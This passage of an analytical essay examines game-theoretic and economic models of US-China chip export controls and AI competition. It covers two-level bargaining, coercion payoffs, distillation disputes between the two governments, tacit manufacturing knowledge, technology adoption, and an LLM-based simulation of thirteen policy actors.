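Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding. American negotiators invited their counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. He admitted that it is difficult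 to prove what would have happened without the summit. In models of economic threats, the target always loses something by giving in, but at Bonn some of the officials who gave in were glad to do so.

Domestic approval also changes which deals are possible. Suppose that Beijing will keep exporting gallium only if it can buy at least 30,000 advanced chips a month, and that the US president would accept anything up to 60,000. If they settle halfway between their limits, they agree on 45,000. If Congress would block anything above 40,000, the halfway point falls to 35,000, so the president gets a better bargain because Congress limits what he can accept, as Schelling predicted. But if an election produces a Congress that accepts no more than 20,000, no deal is possible, although both leaders want one. Political scientists call the range of deals that a government could get approved at home its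 win-set.

Frieden's *Comment* (2026) on the framework of Clayton and colleagues applies similar reasoning to economic pressure. A threat is credible only if the government making it can withstand opposition from the people at home it would hurt, and it works only if it changes the politics of the target country. If the target's army is blocking a concession, for example, offering aid to the government may achieve nothing, while offering it to the army might work. Frieden also points out that a good the target badly needs may be especially profitable for the exporter. Exporters are therefore likely to lobby hard against using a strong choke point, which describes Nvidia's position well.

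The modellers accept much of this. Frieden credits Clayton and colleagues with a useful treatment of domestic politics in part of their paper. A modeller can also include a lobby by adjusting the payoffs, as in the chip sale example. A change in who makes the decision is much harder to include. Most of the American reversals over chips happened under one president, with no change in the countries' basic interests, so a model with fixed national payoffs could not have predicted them.

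### Goals that outsiders can't measure

In Clayton and colleagues' framework, a number, W, represents how much weight a government puts on geopolitical aims compared with its people's consumption. Frieden doubts that anyone can know W. Governments may care about territory, sovereignty, national pride or people abroad who share their religion, and politicians can manipulate some of these concerns. Governments' behaviour isn't a reliable guide to W either, because they act strategically.

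Suppose that an export control costs the United States 10 in lost sales and sets China's capability back by 4 units. A government that values each unit of setback at W would impose the control for the setback alone if W is above 2.5. A government that placed no value on the setback would also impose it if it expected Beijing to give up something worth 12 to have it lifted. The control is therefore consistent with almost any value of W, which makes it hard to tell whether the American chip controls are a threat or a denial of technology.

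Some results hold despite this problem. The most that a state can extract with a threat depends on what the target would lose and on the target's own goals, but not on the sender's W. In the earlier example, a country that would lose 30 from a cut-off would accept a demand for up to 30. If its leaders would sacrifice 25 to avoid being seen to give in to a foreign power, the largest demand they would accept is 5.

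A country's goals can also change with its government. Frieden observes that the Trump administration appears to think the economic order the United States built after 1945 doesn't serve American interests well enough.

When Clayton and colleagues presented their work, the economist John Leahy raised a related question about a dominant state's willingness to use its power. Matteo Maggiori, one of the modellers, replied that their general theory covers states that hold back, according to NBER's *Discussion Summaries*. His example was the United States after the Second World War, which demanded less of Europe than it could have because European recovery was good for America too. His reply answers Leahy, but it also supports Frieden, since an outsider can't easily tell generosity from far-sighted self-interest.

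Frieden suggests studying who defines national security within each country and who gains from that definition. Modellers can also work with less precise estimates. In the RAND model of racing, with the earlier numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the cost of a race passes 12. An analyst needs to know only whether each government's estimate of that cost is above or below 12. This helps when the estimate is 3 or 50, but not when it could be anywhere in between.

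### Knowledge that leaks

Many race models give the winner a lasting prize, which assumes that others can't quickly copy what the winner knows. AI developers can copy a great deal through distillation, which requires only a stronger model's answers.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.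 They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but objected that the companies had got around access restrictions and broken the developers' terms of use.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers' own reports show that they distill Chinese models extensively. It also objected to terms of use that exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The National Law Review published a translation in *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

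The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The ministry's claim that distillation is common doesn't settle whether the companies broke the terms of use, which is a question about access. But a count of tokens doesn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models, so the claim that it is the core of China's progress needs other evidence.

Bessent drew his own conclusion on the day of the accusation: because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Gan's model of a paused leader, in which the follower gains a units a month from its own research and δG from diffusion, can be adapted to test this. If the leader keeps moving at g units a month instead of pausing, the gap G settles where the two speeds are equal, which is at

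G = (g − a)/δ

With Gan's figures of a = 3.4 and δ = 0.132, a leader moving at 16.6 units a month stays 100 units, or about six months, ahead. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Diffusion slows by a quarter | 8 months |
| Diffusion slows by half | 12 months |
| The follower's own research doubles in speed | 4.5 months |

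Bessent is right within this formula as long as the follower's own research is slower than the leader's, because copying contributes nothing once the gap has closed. However, the follower does not keep falling further behind. In April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that as detection improved, companies building on distillation should have little confidence in such "fragile foundations," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the formula, better detection would slow diffusion and widen the gap, but the follower would still end up advancing as fast as the leader.

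Developers also spread knowledge on purpose by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) observes that open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the best ones within months. He expects this to continue only if companies trying to replicate leading models keep succeeding despite other companies' efforts to protect them.

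### Knowledge that stays where it is

Factory skill spreads much more slowly because chip engineers can't write down everything they learn by practice. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. To acquire it, a rival has to hire the people who have it or repeat the practice, whereas it can acquire a model's skills by asking the model questions.

This may help explain why Chinese models are months behind American ones while Chinese chips are years behind. But China also lacks the best machines, so its poor chip yields could come from a lack of skill or a lack of equipment. If skill is the main obstacle, China would stay behind for some time even after it obtained good machines.

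Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagree about what this means for chip sales. Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry. Amodei wrote in January that China will build that industry anyway, but that this will take "many years" and selling chips to China gives it a boost in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Each man's company would benefit if his view prevailed, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

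Some models already allow for both kinds of knowledge. The RAND study gives the second country its own payoff, B, for adopting AGI later, and Baldwin and Krugman's study of memory chips lets costs fall as firms gain experience. It would be a mistake to assume that all technologies are copied at the same speed, because a lead in chip manufacturing can support a long commitment, while a lead in AI models may not last until the next election.

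### Whether the gains come from adoption

Race models center on the moment when somebody builds the decisive system, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than being first to invent it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it spread new machine tools and methods through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them.

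Suppose a country's gain from AI is the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its work that uses them. Country 1 has models worth 100 and uses them in 20% of its work, for a gain of 20. Country 2 has models worth 80 and uses them in 40%, for a gain of 32. If country 1 improves its models by a fifth, its gain rises only to 24. If it instead raises adoption to 32%, its gain matches country 2's without any improvement in its models.

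If adoption takes decades, a lead of a few months matters less, so the first-mover advantage shrinks and the RAND model's threshold for racing falls with it. Slow adoption also means the race has no finish line. Each year becomes another round against the same rival, so the conditions for cooperation in a repeated game apply again.

The case against Ding's view is that AI, unlike machine tools, might install itself if it can do most human work. A government may also need to adopt AI in only a few places. Späth reports that in testing, a 20-person American targeting cell using the Maven system matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army can make a change like that without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

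Späth treats AI as a race between the United States and China that the first to finish wins. He thinks other states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building leading models, so they do better to choose carefully whom they depend on. It is unclear how much of the gain between the two leaders comes from one decisive system. If most of it does, the race models apply, but if little does, China's emphasis on spreading AI through its industries looks like the better strategy.

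### Third countries and linked disputes

A two-player game leaves out the other countries whose cooperation makes a threat effective. In Maggiori's example from finance, bringing Singapore into a US alliance might raise the share of global finance that the United States controls from 95% to 98%. With the formula and values used earlier for a cut-off (β = 0.9, σ = 4), those three points raise the target's loss of output from 59% to 69%. If China won Singapore instead and its share rose from 2% to 5%, the damage it could do would rise only from 0.6% to 1.5%. China would court Singapore mainly to deny it to Washington. A small country can therefore be worth a great deal to both sides and demand a lot in return for its support.

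The modellers don't yet have a full theory of competition between two dominant powers. According to NBER, Maggiori said their framework easily handles two extreme cases. If the powers' networks are separate, as in the Cold War, the model becomes two copies of the one-power case. If the two are perfect substitutes, countries get the benefits of a global enforcer without the costs. The United States and China are somewhere in between, and that case requires working out which countries fall into which sphere of influence. He also said the basic model studies small targets because a dominant state picks on countries that cannot retaliate. China can retaliate, as its rare-earth controls showed, so the estimates of how much a threat can extract apply better to Malaysia than to China.

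Governments also link one dispute to another. Frieden notes that linkage raises the benefit of cooperating but can also raise the benefit of cheating, so it can either help or hurt cooperation. Suppose two states are cooperating on minerals and on chips, and each punishes cheating by never cooperating again. If they keep the disputes separate, a state's payoffs in each round are as follows.

| | Both cooperate | One cheats (cheat's payoff) | Both cheat | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
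|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Chips | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Linked, with cheating on both | 7 | 12 | 4 | 0.625 |

States with a discount factor of 0.7 gain from linking the disputes, because the threat of losing the minerals trade also protects the bargain on chips. At 0.6, linking them destroys cooperation on both, whereas keeping them separate would preserve the minerals trade. Chinese scholars describe Beijing as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce. That makes sense if Beijing doubts that a bargain on chips would last and wants to protect the truce.

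States do not keep these issues entirely separate, though. Shortly after Beijing extended its pause on the minerals ban in November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, helping to meet a pledge from the May summit. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China might have announced the extension early to send Trump a message after he pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back, according to The Straits Times, although no evidence connects the events.

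### A simulation with thirteen actors

Some researchers now use language models to play the many parties that equations leave out. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, simulated 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of 2022. They included both governments, American chipmakers and AI laboratories, Chinese foundries, TSMC, the foreign toolmakers, the European Union, India and Taiwan. A language model played each one, using a file of what that actor had said and done in public. The researchers ran three exercises with two Chinese-made models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B:

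1. The actors argued for ten rounds about whether to expand, keep or adjust the controls. Almost nobody changed position: one move in 370 with DeepSeek's model and 13 in 390 with Qwen. Companies on both sides wanted looser limits, while the American political actors wanted tighter ones.
2. The actors proposed joint projects to each other and could accept or refuse. They formed 77 coalitions in six rounds, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. One bloc planned a chip plant in Arizona closed to China, and the other a $50 billion Chinese chip fund.
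3. The researchers told each actor to include a rival. This time 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the line. Their deals included a class of weaker chips that both sides would verify and leave alone, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. None traded the most advanced chips.

Le and colleagues attribute the difference between 0 and 37 in the second result to the instruction, and treat the line between the blocs as the models' default assumption. They don't read the result as strong evidence that the world is splitting into blocs. Real governments have crossed the line between blocs without such an instruction, in the Busan truce and in the licences for H200 chips.

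Both language models were trained after 2022 on text that probably described how China and America's allies responded to the controls, so they may have been remembering events instead of predicting them. Public records also cover speeches and lobbying better than private negotiation. In a broader test on many policies, one model that saw everything at once scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting whom a policy would help or harm. Separate actors scored lower, at 0.65 without exchanging messages and 0.70 after three rounds of them.

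Longer descriptions of the actors' interests improved Qwen's predictions but made DeepSeek's much worse. Examples of the actors' past behavior helped more consistently. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 similar simulation studies, 15 of which had checked their results only for plausibility. Simulations like this can suggest deals that a negotiator hadn't considered, such as the class of verified weaker chips, but they are a poor guide to how likely any deal is.

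### Reactions that nobody listed

A game theorist has to list each player's options before solving a game. In the earlier example of an economic threat, a country earned 100 with foreign chips and 70 without them. Suppose it could also rent the same chips in a third country and keep 90 after paying the rent. The supplier's government could then demand at most 10, instead of 30, even though the country had spent nothing in advance. Chinese companies found this option in Southeast Asian data centres.

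It was harder to foresee that Beijing would hold back H200 sales that Washington had approved. Maggiori argued that a dominant state may want to sell its key goods cheaply so that other states come to depend on them and fear losing them, and Huang makes a similar case for selling to China. But the target state can recognize this strategy and resist it.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the American officials behind the chip controls never worked through such effects. The controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, hurt the toolmakers and memory firms that supply Nvidia, and led China to restrict critical minerals. The essay's criticism of the planning is stronger than its estimate that the controls cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, because it doesn't show how it arrived at that figure and much of the industry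 has grown enormously since the controls began.

Economists reply that they don't need a list, because the elasticity of substitution, σ, covers any replacement that buyers find. But σ changes with time and effort. A country that loses 95% of its supplies loses 93% of its output if σ is 2, 59% if it is 4 and 32% if it is 8. An analyst who measured σ in the first month of a cut-off would badly overestimate the harm after five years. Frieden mentions that Nazi Germany developed polyurethane to replace rubber and methadone to replace opium. An earlier estimate could not have included either substitute.

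Data on past episodes can help a government predict what kind of reaction to expect, though not which product or supply route will result. Clayton and colleagues' study of earnings calls linked export controls to more research by the targeted firms. Pflueger (2026) notes in *Discussion* that the study linked sanctions instead to firms rearranging their supply chains. Firms that gained from the trade war raised their prices even though they used few foreign inputs.

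### Fables and calibrated models

Economists disagree about whether models should fit the facts. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2026) writes that he never saw a model as a tool for prediction or as something that can be "tested, verified or calibrated", and that in the early 1990s he began to think of models as fables. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma is useful because it makes one piece of reasoning clear, not because it describes the US government. Rubinstein had already asked whether theorists have any right to give advice in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006).

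The alternative is to calibrate a model by choosing numbers that make it reproduce real data, then use it to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Baldwin and Krugman did this for Airbus and found that Europe roughly broke even. The Brander-Spencer model alone couldn't have shown that, because it can produce a large gain or a large loss depending on the numbers. Calibration can also reveal possible flaws in a model. For example, Baldwin and Krugman could match the memory chip industry only by assuming surprisingly weak competition.

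Trade models are good candidates for testing against data. Customs offices publish shipments every month, companies report their sales, and governments have imposed enough controls since 2022 to compare what followed each one. But the results will date quickly because the supply chain is changing in response to the controls.

Models of AGI races are closer to fables than to calibrated models, whatever their authors intend. No state has deployed AGI, so there are no data to fit them to, and using precise numbers, as Gan does, doesn't calibrate a model without data.

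These models can still show that an argument is incomplete. Tan reasoned that a greater danger never makes rivals more cautious, and writing down what happens if both rivals wait was enough to reveal the missing assumption. A government deciding how fast to develop AI also needs to know how large the danger is and how its rival sees it, which it will have to learn from safety research and intelligence.
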